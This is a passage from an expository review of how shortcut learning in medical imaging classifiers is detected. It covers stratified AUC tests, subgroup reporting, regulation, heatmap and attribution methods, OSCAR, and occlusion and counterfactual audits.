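Within TCGA, restricting the test to high-grade tumours preserves most of the ability to rank patients. Moving to CPTAC reduces it more, and the single-biomarker model is close to guessing on high-grade cases there. Another model, which did not use TITAN, scored 0.70 on high-grade TCGA cases but 0.36 on high-grade CPTAC cases, where it ranked tumours without the mutation above tumours with it more often than not.

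Dawood and colleagues attribute that fall to a change in the association between tumour grade and TP53 mutations. High-grade tumours had these mutations more often than lower-grade tumours in TCGA, but less often in CPTAC. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a comparison among high-grade cases holds grade constant, and a model that used only the recorded grade would score 0.50 there, not 0.36. The model may have responded to finer differences within the high-grade category, or to another property whose link with TP53 also changed. The score of 0.36 could also result from a small number of cases.

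A drop within strata is also weaker evidence of a shortcut than the study's title might suggest. Tumours of the same grade resemble each other, so they are harder for any method to rank. The mutation may also cause some of the abnormal appearance that leads a pathologist to assign a high grade. *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Pathology for Molecular Classification of Endometrial Cancer*, a review, reports that models often separate tumours with abnormal p53, the protein made from TP53, better than other molecular types, and suggests that markedly abnormal cell nuclei provide the signal. If that is right, comparing only tumours of equal grade removes part of the mutation's own effect. The stratified AUC still measures how much the model adds for a doctor who already knows the grade.

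### The reviewers' objections

In the published peer-review correspondence, the first reviewer asked whether the failures came from the particular models, since other groups had reported good results with models that predict many properties together. The authors responded with the TITAN experiments. The TITAN models also lost accuracy within strata. For example, their predictions of oestrogen receptor status, which guides hormone treatment in breast cancer, were worse among tumours with a mutation in the gene CDH1. Because three model families showed the same weakness, a fault in one design is unlikely to be the cause.

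The second reviewer suspected that differences between patient populations explained the results. In reply, Dawood and colleagues compared breast cancer patients with and without each biomarker and found only small differences in age and sex, and at most moderate ones in race. They then repeated the analysis on 717 White patients and found much the same pattern, with an AUC for the oestrogen receptor of 0.85 across all 717 and 0.66 among grade 1 tumours. This is reasonable evidence against race as the cause, but it doesn't test for differences between hospitals or scanners.

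The same reviewer wondered whether each combination of mutations had too few training examples. The researchers trained a separate model for each grade, and the AUC for TP53 in breast cancer fell from 0.84 to about 0.73. They take this as a sign that differences between grades had inflated the pooled AUC. But each of these models also had fewer slides to learn from, which could explain the drop too. The researchers concede that a model would need data covering nearly all combinations of the biomarkers to learn to tell them apart, which current collections cannot provide.

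Two reviewers questioned Dawood and colleagues about clinical use. One asked why an oncologist would accept a model that predicts oestrogen receptor status with 90 per cent accuracy when a standard antibody test measures it directly. The other asked what a "sufficiently high" accuracy would be. Dawood and colleagues declined to name a single AUC, because the requirement depends on how common the biomarker is and on the consequences of an error. They think current models are suitable for deciding whom to test first, but not for replacing the laboratory test, which is still needed to confirm the result. The journal received only one report on the revised manuscript, from the third reviewer, who had praised the original. The other two submitted no assessment of the written replies to their objections.

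### Mutation models on laser-cut tissue

A slide label such as "EGFR-mutated" applies to a whole tumour, which may contain several kinds of tissue. In *Deceptive learning in histopathology* (2022; final version 2024), Shahamatdar, Saeed-Vafa and colleagues obtained finer labels through laser capture microdissection, in which a laser cuts chosen groups of cells out of a tissue section so that a laboratory can analyse their DNA separately. They matched the results to the corresponding regions on neighbouring slides so that they could test the models on regions of known mutation status.

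One task was to distinguish lung cancers with a KRAS mutation from those with an EGFR mutation. The networks performed better than chance on ordinary test slides but failed on the laser-cut regions. Shahamatdar and colleagues concluded that the networks had used the tumour's histological subtype (its type as judged by how its cells look and are arranged), which is correlated with the mutation. They found the networks' strategies trustworthy on two other tasks, detecting tumour and identifying the organ in which a cancer began. The failure was specific to molecular prediction, for which pathologists have no visual criteria.

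Larger and newer models have done much better on a related task. *The role of artificial intelligence-based foundation models and “copilots” in cancer pathology* summarises work by Campanella and colleagues, who adapted a foundation model to predict EGFR mutations using 8,461 slides of lung adenocarcinoma. The mean AUC was 0.847 internally, 0.870 at outside centres and 0.890 in a silent trial, in which the model processed new patients' slides without influencing their care. The researchers estimate that the model could reduce the need for rapid molecular tests by up to 43 per cent.

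This is the relevant kind of evidence for anyone who judges models by performance, and it is a serious counterexample to the idea that mutation models fail outside their training data. It does not show whether the model detects the mutation or the subtype. The link between the two is biological and probably similar at most hospitals, so a model that relied on subtype could also pass external validation. Such a model would make errors on patients whose subtype and mutation don't match in the usual way, and an auditor could look for these errors by calculating the AUC within each subtype.

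### Searching for failing groups without labels

Testing a model separately on different patient groups requires a record of the property that defines those groups. Slice discovery methods look for groups on which a model fails when that property wasn't recorded. Olesen and colleagues used such a method to reach their chest-drain findings. They describe four common steps, although some methods skip the second.

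1. A network converts each image into a list of numbers. Most methods take this list from the classifier under examination, just before its final decision, so that images the classifier treats alike end up close together. Some newer methods use a separate network trained on images with captions, which can also generate a description of the group.
2. A further calculation shortens the list, because clusters are hard to find among thousands of numbers per image. Olesen and colleagues inserted an extra layer with 128 outputs into the classifier and trained only that layer on the original task, so that the shorter list would retain what the classifier uses.
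3. A clustering method divides the images into groups, called slices. They used a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping clouds of points, and handled patients with and without the disease separately.
4. The method ranks the slices by performance. They used the Brier score and resampled each slice many times to estimate its uncertainty. The worst slice was the one whose score was poor even at the favourable end of its range, which keeps a tiny slice from winning by bad luck alone.

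A person then has to look at the images and work out what they share. When Olesen and colleagues applied the method to atelectasis, they noticed that the best and worst slices seemed to differ in how often electrocardiogram (ECG) cables appeared. They labelled 100 images from each slice to check.

| Patients | Worst slice: images with ECG cables | Best slice: images with ECG cables |
|---|---|---|
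| Without atelectasis | 95 per cent | 10 per cent |
| With atelectasis | 50 per cent | 99 per cent |

This pattern is expected if the model uses cables as a sign of atelectasis. Patients with cables get high scores whether or not they are ill, so the scores are too high only for the healthy ones. The researchers needed labels for only 400 images because they had already used the search to find the extremes.

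The evidence is still correlational. Patients with cables may be sicker or lie in a different position, and a clustering method will return a worst slice for any model, including a sound one. A discovered slice is therefore a hypothesis that needs testing on other images. Olesen and colleagues also note as a limitation that both drains and cables are visible to a human viewer. If the images in a slice share a property that nobody can see, the search may find the failure without anyone being able to name it.

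### How often developers publish subgroup results

Published results for separate patient groups are rare, even when the groups are defined by properties that hospitals routinely record. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI-based products*, reviewed 545 validation studies of 252 commercial radiology products. According to the breakdown in the Dutch outlet ICT&health, 392 studies stated how many patients belonged to at least one group defined by sex, age, or race and ethnicity, but only 83 reported the product's performance in such a group. Six of those 83 left out the number of patients, so only 77 studies, or 14 per cent of the total, reported both. More than half of the products, 135, had only one validation study of any kind, and the share of studies with subgroup results had not clearly risen over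 the years.

Walston and colleagues also calculated how bad a hidden gap could be. The average sensitivity in the studies they collected was 84 per cent, which means 16 misses among 100 ill patients. If 53 of the 100 are men and all 16 misses are men, sensitivity is 37/53 for men, or 70 per cent, and 100 per cent for women. In general, for a group that makes up a share x of the ill patients, the lowest possible sensitivity is

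S_min = 1 − (1 − S) / x

where S is the overall sensitivity and negative results count as zero. A group that makes up 14 per cent of the ill patients could have a sensitivity of zero while the overall figure stayed at 84 per cent. These are worst cases, not estimates of what the products do. The review also used each group's share of all patients, which may differ from its share of the ill.

Publishing the numbers would not help much if the groups were too small. Walston and colleagues calculated that a study of a tuberculosis product with a sensitivity of about 90 per cent needs about 139 patients with tuberculosis of each sex to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 85 and 95 per cent. If one patient in ten has the disease, the study needs about 2,800 patients in total. One published study they use as an example had 1,232 patients, of whom 132 had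 tuberculosis, fewer than the number needed for one sex alone. By this standard, 67 per cent of the tuberculosis datasets were at risk of being too small, according to Osaka Metropolitan University's *Check for copycat bias in medical AI* (2026).

The review covers only demographic groups. A study could report sex, age and ethnicity in full and still give no information about patients with and without chest drains.

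### What regulators ask for

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance titled *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends that manufacturers test on data independent of the training data and report performance both overall and for relevant subgroups. Unlike a regulation, guidance does not bind manufacturers.

The European Union's AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk systems, which include most diagnostic imaging software, to test on data sufficiently representative of the intended patients and to examine their data for biases that could affect health. The instructions for use must state, where appropriate, how the system performs on specific groups of people. These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National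 Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Neither text specifies which groups a manufacturer must test or how large they must be. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that the MIT Critical Data team has proposed firmer rules, with three stages of evidence. Manufacturers would first validate a product on diverse existing data and be required to report patient demographics. They would then run a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and later a trial at several centres with at least 2,000 patients and subgroup analyses fixed in advance. Even 2,000 patients would be too few for the tuberculosis example, because if one in ten were ill, the trial would include only about 100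 ill patients of each sex.

Fixing the subgroups in advance prevents a manufacturer from later choosing those with the best results, but it does not help patients who were never in the study. One of the researchers, Ordóñez, told AuntMinnie that a third of radiology trials excluded pregnant patients and almost all excluded children.

### Where these tests run out

Stratified tests can only group patients by recorded properties, and the number of groups grows quickly with each added property. Ten yes-or-no properties define 1,024 combinations. If the 8,221 patients in Dawood and colleagues' study were spread evenly, each combination would have about eight, but real patients are spread unevenly, so some combinations would have fewer. In practice, auditors test one or two properties at a time, so they can miss a failure that occurs only in a rare combination.

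Testing at new hospitals exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut behaves differently there. The Indiana data exposed the pneumonia model's shortcut because the link between source and disease was missing. Chest drains are standard treatment for pneumothorax almost everywhere, so a model that detects the drains could score well on several continents. A shortcut can also go undetected when researchers assemble an outside test set in the same flawed way as the training set, for example by taking COVID-19 cases from one source and healthy controls from another.

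A model that relies on a shortcut can score higher at a new hospital than it did originally. Suppose the grade-detecting model from the worked example is tested at a hospital where 90 of 100 high-grade tumours and 5 of 100 low-grade tumours have the mutation. Its AUC rises from 0.81 to 0.93, although it still detects only grade. An external AUC is therefore hard to interpret without a table showing how often the label and the suspected shortcut occur together at the new hospital. Dawood and colleagues ask developers to publish these co-occurrence patterns for their training and test data.

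## The case for inspecting heatmaps and attention maps

Supporters value heatmaps because they can reveal a shortcut that no one had suspected, whereas tabulating how often a shortcut and a label occur together requires someone to suspect the shortcut first. A developer can compute a heatmap for an existing image, without new patients or extra labels. A radiologist who sees that the map is brightest over the lettering in the corner of the film will recognise the problem at once.

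*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) lists text markers, chest drains and ink marks on skin among the shortcuts that earlier studies have found, and notes that researchers often use heatmaps to picture such failures. In their review for the computational pathology group of MICCAI, an international society for medical image computing, Innani and colleagues argue that explanations are not always required but contribute strongly to trust, especially when a technology is new and the decisions are serious. They see a map as a quick first check that a pathology model responds to tumour or immune cells rather than to pen marks or tissue folds.

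Each kind of heatmap defines importance differently, so the same colour can mean different things on two maps.

### Input gradients

Let f(x) be the model's score for an image x with pixels x₁, x₂ and so on. The gradient ∂f/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when pixel i becomes slightly brighter and all the others stay the same. An early paper on these maps, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), calls them saliency maps. They usually show only the size of the gradient:

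Sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

Software obtains the gradients for all pixels in one backward pass, the same kind of calculation that training uses to adjust the parameters.

The number measures sensitivity to a tiny change, which can differ greatly from a pixel's contribution to the score. Let a and b, each between 0 and 1, stand for how clearly an image shows a chest drain and the edge of a collapsed lung, and suppose the model computes

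f = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

Either sign alone brings the score to 1. When both are fully visible, making one slightly fainter doesn't change the score, so both gradients are 0 even though the score would be 0 without the two signs. Innani and colleagues add that gradient maps are noisy, vary with small differences in colour or scanner, and often emphasise edges. A common remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps from many copies of the image with random noise added, which requires another backward pass for each copy.

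### Grad-CAM

Convolutional networks turn an image into a stack of small grids called feature maps, each of which responds to some learned pattern. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a heatmap built from the last of these stacks. If Aₖ(u) is the value of feature map k at grid position u, and each map has m positions, the method first computes a weight for each feature map and then adds the weighted maps together:

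cₖ = (1/m) Σᵤ ∂f/∂Aₖ(u)

L(u) = max(0, Σₖ cₖ Aₖ(u))

A high L(u) means that position u contains patterns that tend to raise the score. For example, suppose two feature maps have weights of 0.5 and −0.3. Where their values are 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 1.7. Where their values are 0 and 3, the sum is −0.9, and the method replaces it with 0. A region that lowers the score therefore looks the same as a region with no effect.

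The heatmap is coarse. In ResNet50, a common network, the last feature maps of an image 224 pixels wide are only 7 by 7, so the heatmap has 49 values, which software smoothly enlarges to cover the image. On a chest film about 40 centimetres wide, each value covers an area nearly 6 centimetres across. This is much wider than a chest drain, so a bright area may contain both the drain and the lung edge beside it.

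The paper also reports a study in which these maps helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one. This suggests that non-specialists can learn something from the maps, though picking the better of two networks is easier than spotting an unknown shortcut in one.

### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) deals with the problem of vanishing gradients by averaging them along a path. The method starts from a baseline image x′, often a black one, and moves in a straight line to the real image x:

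IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The values over all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the example with the drain and the lung edge, both signs grow from 0 to 1 along the path. The gradient for each is 1 − α, which averages 0.5, so each sign receives 0.5 and the two add up to the score of 1. Although the drain receives 0.5, erasing it would leave the score at 1, because the lung edge alone is enough to produce that score.

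Computers approximate the integral in steps. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), 20 to 300 steps bring the result within 5 per cent, but the choice of baseline remains an open question. That choice matters a great deal in radiology because a black baseline makes the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ close to zero for every dark pixel, and the air of a pneumothorax is dark on a radiograph. The map then assigns little importance to the area that shows the disease. On a pathology slide, a black baseline resembles neither tissue nor bare glass.

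The method is also slow on slides. At 50 steps per patch, the average CAMELYON16 slide would need about half a million passes through the encoder. Innani and colleagues say that detailed methods like this one often take hours per slide, which pushes most researchers towards faster, less faithful maps.

### SHAP values

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The players here are features, such as regions of an image. Let N be the set of all n features and v(S) the model's expected score when it receives only the features in a set S and typical values for the rest. The SHAP value of feature i is

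φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. In words, the formula adds the features in every possible order and averages the change when feature i comes in. Suppose a pneumothorax model scores 0.1 with neither sign, 0.8 with the drain alone, 0.4 with the lung edge alone and 0.9 with both. The drain adds 0.7 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.6. The lung edge adds 0.3 or 0.1, which averages 0.2. Together they account for the rise from 0.1 to 0.9. In general, as *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) explains, the values share out the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

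Even 20 regions give about a million sets to score. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, so no known method is fast when there are many features. Practical versions such as Kernel SHAP sample some of the sets and assume that the features are independent. Drains and collapsed lungs are far from independent, so the calculation relies partly on combinations that hospitals rarely see. Innani and colleagues recommend SHAP mainly for models whose inputs pathologists can already interpret, such as cell densities or gland counts, and advise against it for MIL models that work on patch features.

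### Attention maps on slides

An attention map colours each patch of a slide by the attention weight the model computed to make its prediction, so the map needs no further calculation. On the average CAMELYON16 slide, equal weights would be about 0.0001 each, so a patch with a weight of 0.01 counts a hundred times as much as it would under equal weighting. Viewing software often stretches the colours to fit each slide's range of weights, so a slide with nearly equal weights can still show a bright red spot.

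Attention weights are always positive, so they do not show whether a patch raised or lowered the score. A patch of healthy tissue can get a high weight because it helps the model predict that the slide is negative. Innani and colleagues therefore find high attention easier to interpret on positive slides than on negative ones. They also caution that the averaging step can distort gradients, so replacing attention with Grad-CAM does not necessarily improve a slide map.

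| Map | Extra computation | Finest detail | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | One backward pass | One pixel | Lost when the map shows only size |
| Grad-CAM | One backward pass, down to the last feature maps | One grid cell, 32 pixels wide in ResNet50 | Only regions that raise the score appear |
| Integrated gradients | Usually 20 to 300 backward passes | One pixel | Yes, relative to the baseline |
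| SHAP | Up to 2ⁿ scores for n regions, fewer with sampling | Whatever regions the auditor defines | Yes, relative to the average prediction |
| Attention map | None | One patch | No |

### OSCAR, a statistical test on many maps

Someone who looks through maps one at a time may remember the striking ones and overlook a weak pattern that recurs across thousands. Inspection also fails if people cannot see the cue. For example, networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, but clinicians generally cannot point to the features that reveal it. Achara and colleagues designed OSCAR for such cases. It uses a six-step procedure to test whether a disease model ranks the regions of an image the same way as a model that predicts a suspected attribute, such as sex.

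1. The auditor assembles three models with the same design. Besides the audited model, there is a reference model, which learns the same task from data in which the disease is about equally common in both sexes, and a sex model, which learns to predict sex from those balanced data.
2. Software computes a heatmap, by default Grad-CAM, for each model on every test image.
3. It divides all the maps into the same regions, averages the values in each region, and ranks the regions of each image from most to least important. The regions can be squares of a grid, areas that follow edges in the images, or parts of an anatomical atlas.
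4. It takes the median rank of each region over the test set, which gives one rank profile per model.
5. It computes the partial correlation between the profiles of the audited model and the sex model, holding the reference profile constant.
6. It maps how much each region contributes to that correlation.

The reference model is there because any two models of chest radiographs will probably rank the chest above the empty corners. If r_AS, r_AR and r_SR are the ordinary correlations between the audited (A), sex (S) and reference (R) profiles, the partial correlation is

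ρ = (r_AS − r_AR × r_SR) / √[(1 − r_AR²)(1 − r_SR²)]

With invented values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, this gives 0.6/0.79, or about 0.76, so most of the agreement between the audited model and the sex model would remain after removing what both share with the reference.

Achara and colleagues deliberately built shortcuts into three training sets. One had 10,000 CheXpert radiographs: 4,975 of women with a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), 4,975 of men without one, and only 25 each of women without an effusion and men with one. On a balanced test set, a ResNet50 trained on these images was right only about 26 per cent of the time in its worst group, so it had clearly learned the shortcut. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for the ResNet50 and 0.76 to 0.80 for an InceptionV3. It was 0.85 to 0.97 on photographs of faces, where the task was hair colour and the shortcut was gender, and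 0.89 on brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where the shortcut was sex.

High correlations would mean little if sound models produced them too, so the team raised the share of images that broke the link to 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent. The correlation fell towards zero on the radiographs and became negative on the faces. A simpler check barely distinguished the most biased ResNet50 model from the balanced one. A small classifier trained to predict sex from the models' internal features had an AUC of 0.92 for the most biased model and 0.91 for the balanced one. Both contained information about sex, but their accuracy in the worst group differed greatly.

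The p-values are less convincing than this experiment. The researchers calculated them by shuffling the regions 10,000 times, which treats neighbouring regions as unrelated. Stretching a 49-value Grad-CAM map over a finer grid automatically gives neighbouring regions similar ranks. Two smooth maps will correlate by chance more often than shuffled ones, so the p-values are probably too small.

The researchers also tried to repair the models by weakening the suspect regions inside the network and strengthening the task regions. On faces, this raised the ResNet50's accuracy in its worst group from 21 to 75 per cent, while maps with displaced regions left it at about 21 per cent on average, which is good evidence that the regions mattered to the prediction. On the chest radiographs, it raised worst-group accuracy only from 26 to 30 per cent for ResNet50 and slightly lowered it for InceptionV3.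 The researchers suggest this is because effusions appear in different places and signs of sex, perhaps including the shadow of breast tissue, are spread over the image.

OSCAR lacks some of the advantages of heatmaps. An auditor needs the training data, a label for the suspected attribute and two extra models, which a hospital using a commercial product will rarely have. The images must also line up, so that a region covers the same anatomy in every patient. Chest X-rays roughly do, but tissue on a slide has no standard position.

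### Finding several shortcuts in one dataset

OSCAR combines the whole test set into one profile per model, so it can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different patients. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam et al., 2026) keeps the ranks of each image separate and uses the same three kinds of model to compute two maps per image. The shortcut map marks regions that support the agreement between the audited and attribute models, after removing what the reference model explains. The task map marks regions that support the agreement between the audited and reference models, after removing what the attribute model explains.

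A program then joins each image's two maps into one list of numbers and looks for similar lists. It uses either K-means, which puts each image in a single group, or non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which describes an image as a mixture of several patterns. The main experiments used NMF with eight groups. The underlying heatmaps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among each layer's inputs, keeping the total constant. An auditor looks at each group's average maps, ten most typical images and error rate.

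The team again planted the shortcuts, this time in five datasets: faces, CheXpert radiographs, birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, skin lesions, and Camelyon17's patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. In 29,000 of the 30,000 Camelyon17 training patches, tumour came from two of the hospitals and normal tissue from the other three. On the radiographs, the shortcut maps concentrated around the shadow of the breast or below the lungs, while the task maps concentrated on the lungs.

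To see whether the groups help an auditor find errors, the researchers measured each group's error rate on half of the test images and used it to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest 20 per cent contained between 31.5 and 73.8 per cent of all errors, depending on the dataset and network, compared with 20 per cent for a random selection. For radiographs, the figures were 57 per cent with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of small squares, and 40 per cent with ResNet50. After retraining, only 26 to 53 per cent of the selected images were the same, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. The method therefore identifies risky kinds of image more reliably than particular patients.

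The researchers then hid one-eighth of the image regions, chosen according to the group maps. The table gives the resulting change in the vision transformer's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Regions hidden | Chest radiographs | Lymph-node patches |
|---|---|---|
| High task values | −11.3 | −5.1 |
| Random | −6.5 | −3.6 |
| High shortcut values | +1.1 | −3.5 |

On radiographs, the maps distinguished the regions the model relied on from those it didn't need. On lymph-node patches, hiding the shortcut regions reduced accuracy about as much as hiding random ones and widened the gap between the best and worst groups by 7.9 points. Achara and colleagues attribute such results to differences in staining and scanning between hospitals, which affect the whole patch and leave few specific regions for a map to locate.

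The calculation behind a shortcut map rewards agreement in either direction, so a region can appear bright because both models ranked it lower than expected. The researchers say that these maps do not measure absolute importance or prove a causal shortcut. Each analysis covers only one attribute, which someone has to name and label beforehand.

### The MICCAI group's recommendations

Innani and colleagues surveyed more than 100 pathology studies and concluded that no single method is best, so they match methods to the question an auditor wants to answer. To see where a model focused, they recommend Grad-CAM or attention maps. For closed commercial products, they recommend LIME or RISE, which estimate importance by hiding parts of the image and recording the score. To measure how much each part contributed, they recommend integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation or the related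 DeepLIFT. Before anyone claims that a region drives the prediction, they require an experiment that changes the region, preferably by blurring it or filling it with neighbouring tissue, because black squares don't occur on real slides.

They also suggest other tools for clinical reasons and for borderline cases. Concept-based methods measure whether a model responds to a feature pathologists have a name for, such as dead tissue. Counterfactual images show which small change would reverse a prediction. Similar training cases help show whether the model has learned a consistent pattern.

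The review's most practical advice is to report at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method and describe where they disagree. Agreement is further evidence that a region matters, while disagreement may come from a flaw in one method or from a case that a pathologist should review. Developers should also state the settings that can change a map, such as the baseline or the network layer, and compare maps across scanners and hospitals. Few of the reviewed studies combined tests of influence, clinical meaning and consistency between hospitals.

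The group proposes that regulators set stricter requirements for riskier products. A visual explanation may be enough for a program that only sorts slides before a pathologist reads them. Moderate-risk products should come with numerical importance scores and tests of their accuracy, and high-risk products should come with several explanation methods checked at several hospitals. These proposals rest on a narrative review and its authors' judgement. No trial has compared products audited this way with products audited without explanations, and the field has no shared set of slides with known correct explanations.

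### What the view has to establish

Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, accept that a heatmap may expose a confounder, but object that most methods do not define what makes an explanation valid and leave that judgement to the viewer. A map that highlights a tumour looks right to a pathologist, yet a method that tends to highlight sharp edges and crowded nuclei could mark the same area even if the model does not use tumours to make its predictions.

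Supporters of inspection therefore have to show that a map highlights what the prediction depends on. Changing a highlighted region should alter the model's score more than changing an unhighlighted region of the same size, and researchers have devised several tests of this kind. This evidence matters most when a map looks reassuring. An auditor who sees a pen mark highlighted can cover the mark and run the model again. But when a map highlights only tumour, the auditor can rule out reliance on a pen mark only if the method would have highlighted the mark in a model that relied on it.

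## The case for altering regions and measuring the change

Saying that a tumour drives a positive prediction means that the prediction would have been different without the tumour. Some researchers therefore remove the tumour from the image and run the model again. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues argue that this tests a hypothesis about the model rather than describing it.

Let f(X) be the model's score for an image X, and let S be a region of that image. The effect of the region is

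E(S) = f(X) − f(X without S)

If a slide scores 0.92 and the same slide without its tumour scores 0.15, the effect of the tumour is 0.77. A positive effect means that the region raised the score, and a negative effect means that it held the score down. When an auditor adds a region, the effect is the score with the region minus the score without it. (The supplement by Kaczmarzyk and colleagues gives the removal formula in both directions, so anyone comparing published effects should check the sign.)

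Unlike SHAP values, these effects need not add up to the effect of removing all the regions together. In the earlier example where either a chest drain or a lung edge brings the score to 1, removing only one of them has no effect, but removing both lowers the score to 0. An auditor therefore has to decide which regions to remove together, as well as what to replace them with.

### Occlusion

The simplest method, occlusion, covers a small square of the image with a grey box, records the model's score, then moves the box and repeats. The resulting heatmap looks like any other, but each value is the measured change in the score when that part of the image was covered. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) groups occlusion with other methods that remove part of the input, for example by blurring it.

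On a radiograph 320 pixels square, a 32-pixel square box moved 16 pixels at a time has 19 positions in each direction. A full map therefore takes 361 runs of the model, plus one for the intact image. If the film is 40 centimetres wide, the box is 4 centimetres wide. That is enough to hide a metal marker but only a short piece of a chest drain, and the model may still detect the drain from the rest. The measured effect could then be near zero at every position even though the model relies on the drain. A much larger box would hide the whole drain, but also much of the lung.

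One remedy is to cover several regions at once. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) calculated SHAP values by dividing each image into small areas and covering different combinations of them, using 1,000 evaluations.

### Masking an annotated region

If an auditor already knows where the disease should be visible, there is no need to search the whole image. Sourget and colleagues prepared five versions of each image:

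- the full image
- the image with the relevant region hidden along its exact outline
- the image with a rectangle around that region hidden
- only the region, cut out along its exact outline
- only the rectangle

The researchers trained a separate model on each of the five versions and tested every model on all five, which gives 25 combinations. The region was the lungs on 93,203 chest radiographs and the optic disc on 1,345 photographs of the retina. The optic disc is where the nerve leaves the eye, and doctors examine it for signs of glaucoma. Outlining that many lungs by hand would have been very expensive, so the researchers used a program and kept only the outlines with an estimated quality score above 0.7.

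Hiding the region only at test time shows whether an existing model depends on it. Hiding it in the training images as well shows whether the rest of the image predicts the label. If a model trained this way scores high, a shortcut is available, but a model trained on full images may not use it.

Retraining can also make a shortcut look harmless. DeGrave retrained COVID-19 detection models on radiographs cropped to the central 75 per cent, which removed the text markers near the edges. Performance on outside data did not improve. Other tests had shown that the original models used the markers, so the retrained models probably switched to other shortcuts.

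A mask can itself reveal the label. On the retinal photographs, models had an AUC of 0.68 on full images, 0.78 on the disc alone, and 0.58 without the disc, or 0.44 when the whole rectangle around it was hidden. This is roughly what we would expect if the disc carries the signal. But a mask that follows the disc's exact outline also reveals its size, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. When Sourget and colleagues enlarged the masks for only one class of images, the disc-only model's AUC reached 1.0 at the smallest enlargement they tried. Part of the 0.78 may therefore come from the size or shape of the cut-out. Using masks of equal size for every image would remove that cue.

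The area outside the mask may also contain legitimate evidence. Hiding only the lungs leaves an enlarged heart visible, while a rectangle around both lungs covers much of it. The researchers therefore asked a radiology resident to read 75 images, three for each combination of five conditions and five image versions. If a doctor can make the diagnosis from what is left, a model's success on the same images isn't evidence of a shortcut.

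### Swapping parts of two radiographs

An auditor can also fill the removed region with a piece of another real image. DeGrave swapped laterality markers, the letters that label a patient's left or right side, between a radiograph of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The models' scores were log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability of COVID-19.

| Radiograph | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Probability before | Probability after |
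|---|---|---|---|---|
| With COVID-19 | 10.00 | 4.37 | 0.99995 | 0.988 |
| Without COVID-19 | −13.86 | −0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.498 |

The marker had a large effect on the log-odds for both images, but its effect on the first image's probability was only 0.012 because the score started so close to 1. Auditors should therefore state which scale they used and, for very confident models, report log-odds as well.

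Replacing any part of an image might change the score somewhat. As a control, DeGrave swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. If r of the n random swaps change the score more than the marker swap does, then

p-value = (r + 1) / (n + 1)

For the image with COVID-19, no random swap had as large an effect, so the p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.001. For the other image, it was 0.005, which corresponds to four random swaps with a larger effect. A single pair could be unusual, so the experiment continued with 20 randomly chosen radiographs with markers. In all 20, the marker swap changed the score more than the average random swap did.

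### Generated counterfactual images

Hiding or swapping a region can show that something in it matters, but not which property. Ghassemi and colleagues criticized heatmaps for the same limitation. A generative model, a network that produces images, can change a property while leaving the region in place.

For the COVID-19 radiographs, DeGrave used a CycleGAN, in which one network makes positive images look negative and another does the reverse, while two more learn to distinguish the edited images from real ones. Training also penalises the first two networks if an image translated there and back differs from the original. The edited radiographs had clearer or cloudier lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but also different markers and image borders. Because a CycleGAN learns from the two collections of images, not from the classifier, the edits by themselves show only which cues were available.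 But the classifiers reliably reversed their predictions on the edited images, so the edits included cues the classifiers used.

DeGrave then worked with dermatologists to audit five skin cancer classifiers, including two smartphone apps. This time the generator trained together with the classifier under audit and learned to make small, realistic changes that moved the classifier's score. The auditors set the score and examined the changes that produced it, rather than making a chosen change and measuring the score, as audits usually do.

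For each photograph, the generator made one version meant to be classified as benign and one meant to be classified as malignant. The team discarded pairs that did not cross the classifier's threshold or had visible flaws. Two dermatologists examined the remaining pairs in random order without knowing which version was which. They recorded which image looked more like a melanoma and how the images differed. The study covered two image collections and five classifiers, which required ten generators and thousands of generated images.

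Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference within the generated pairs for every classifier, and dermatologists use that sign too. But the pairs also differed in the surrounding skin, such as in brown spots, hair and a pink tint. Since a pair can differ in several ways at once, the team tested the tint separately by shifting the colour of 20,260 photographs. Pinker images got more benign scores from one classifier and more malignant scores from another, which matched the generated pairs. The largest average change in score was a drop of 0.17.

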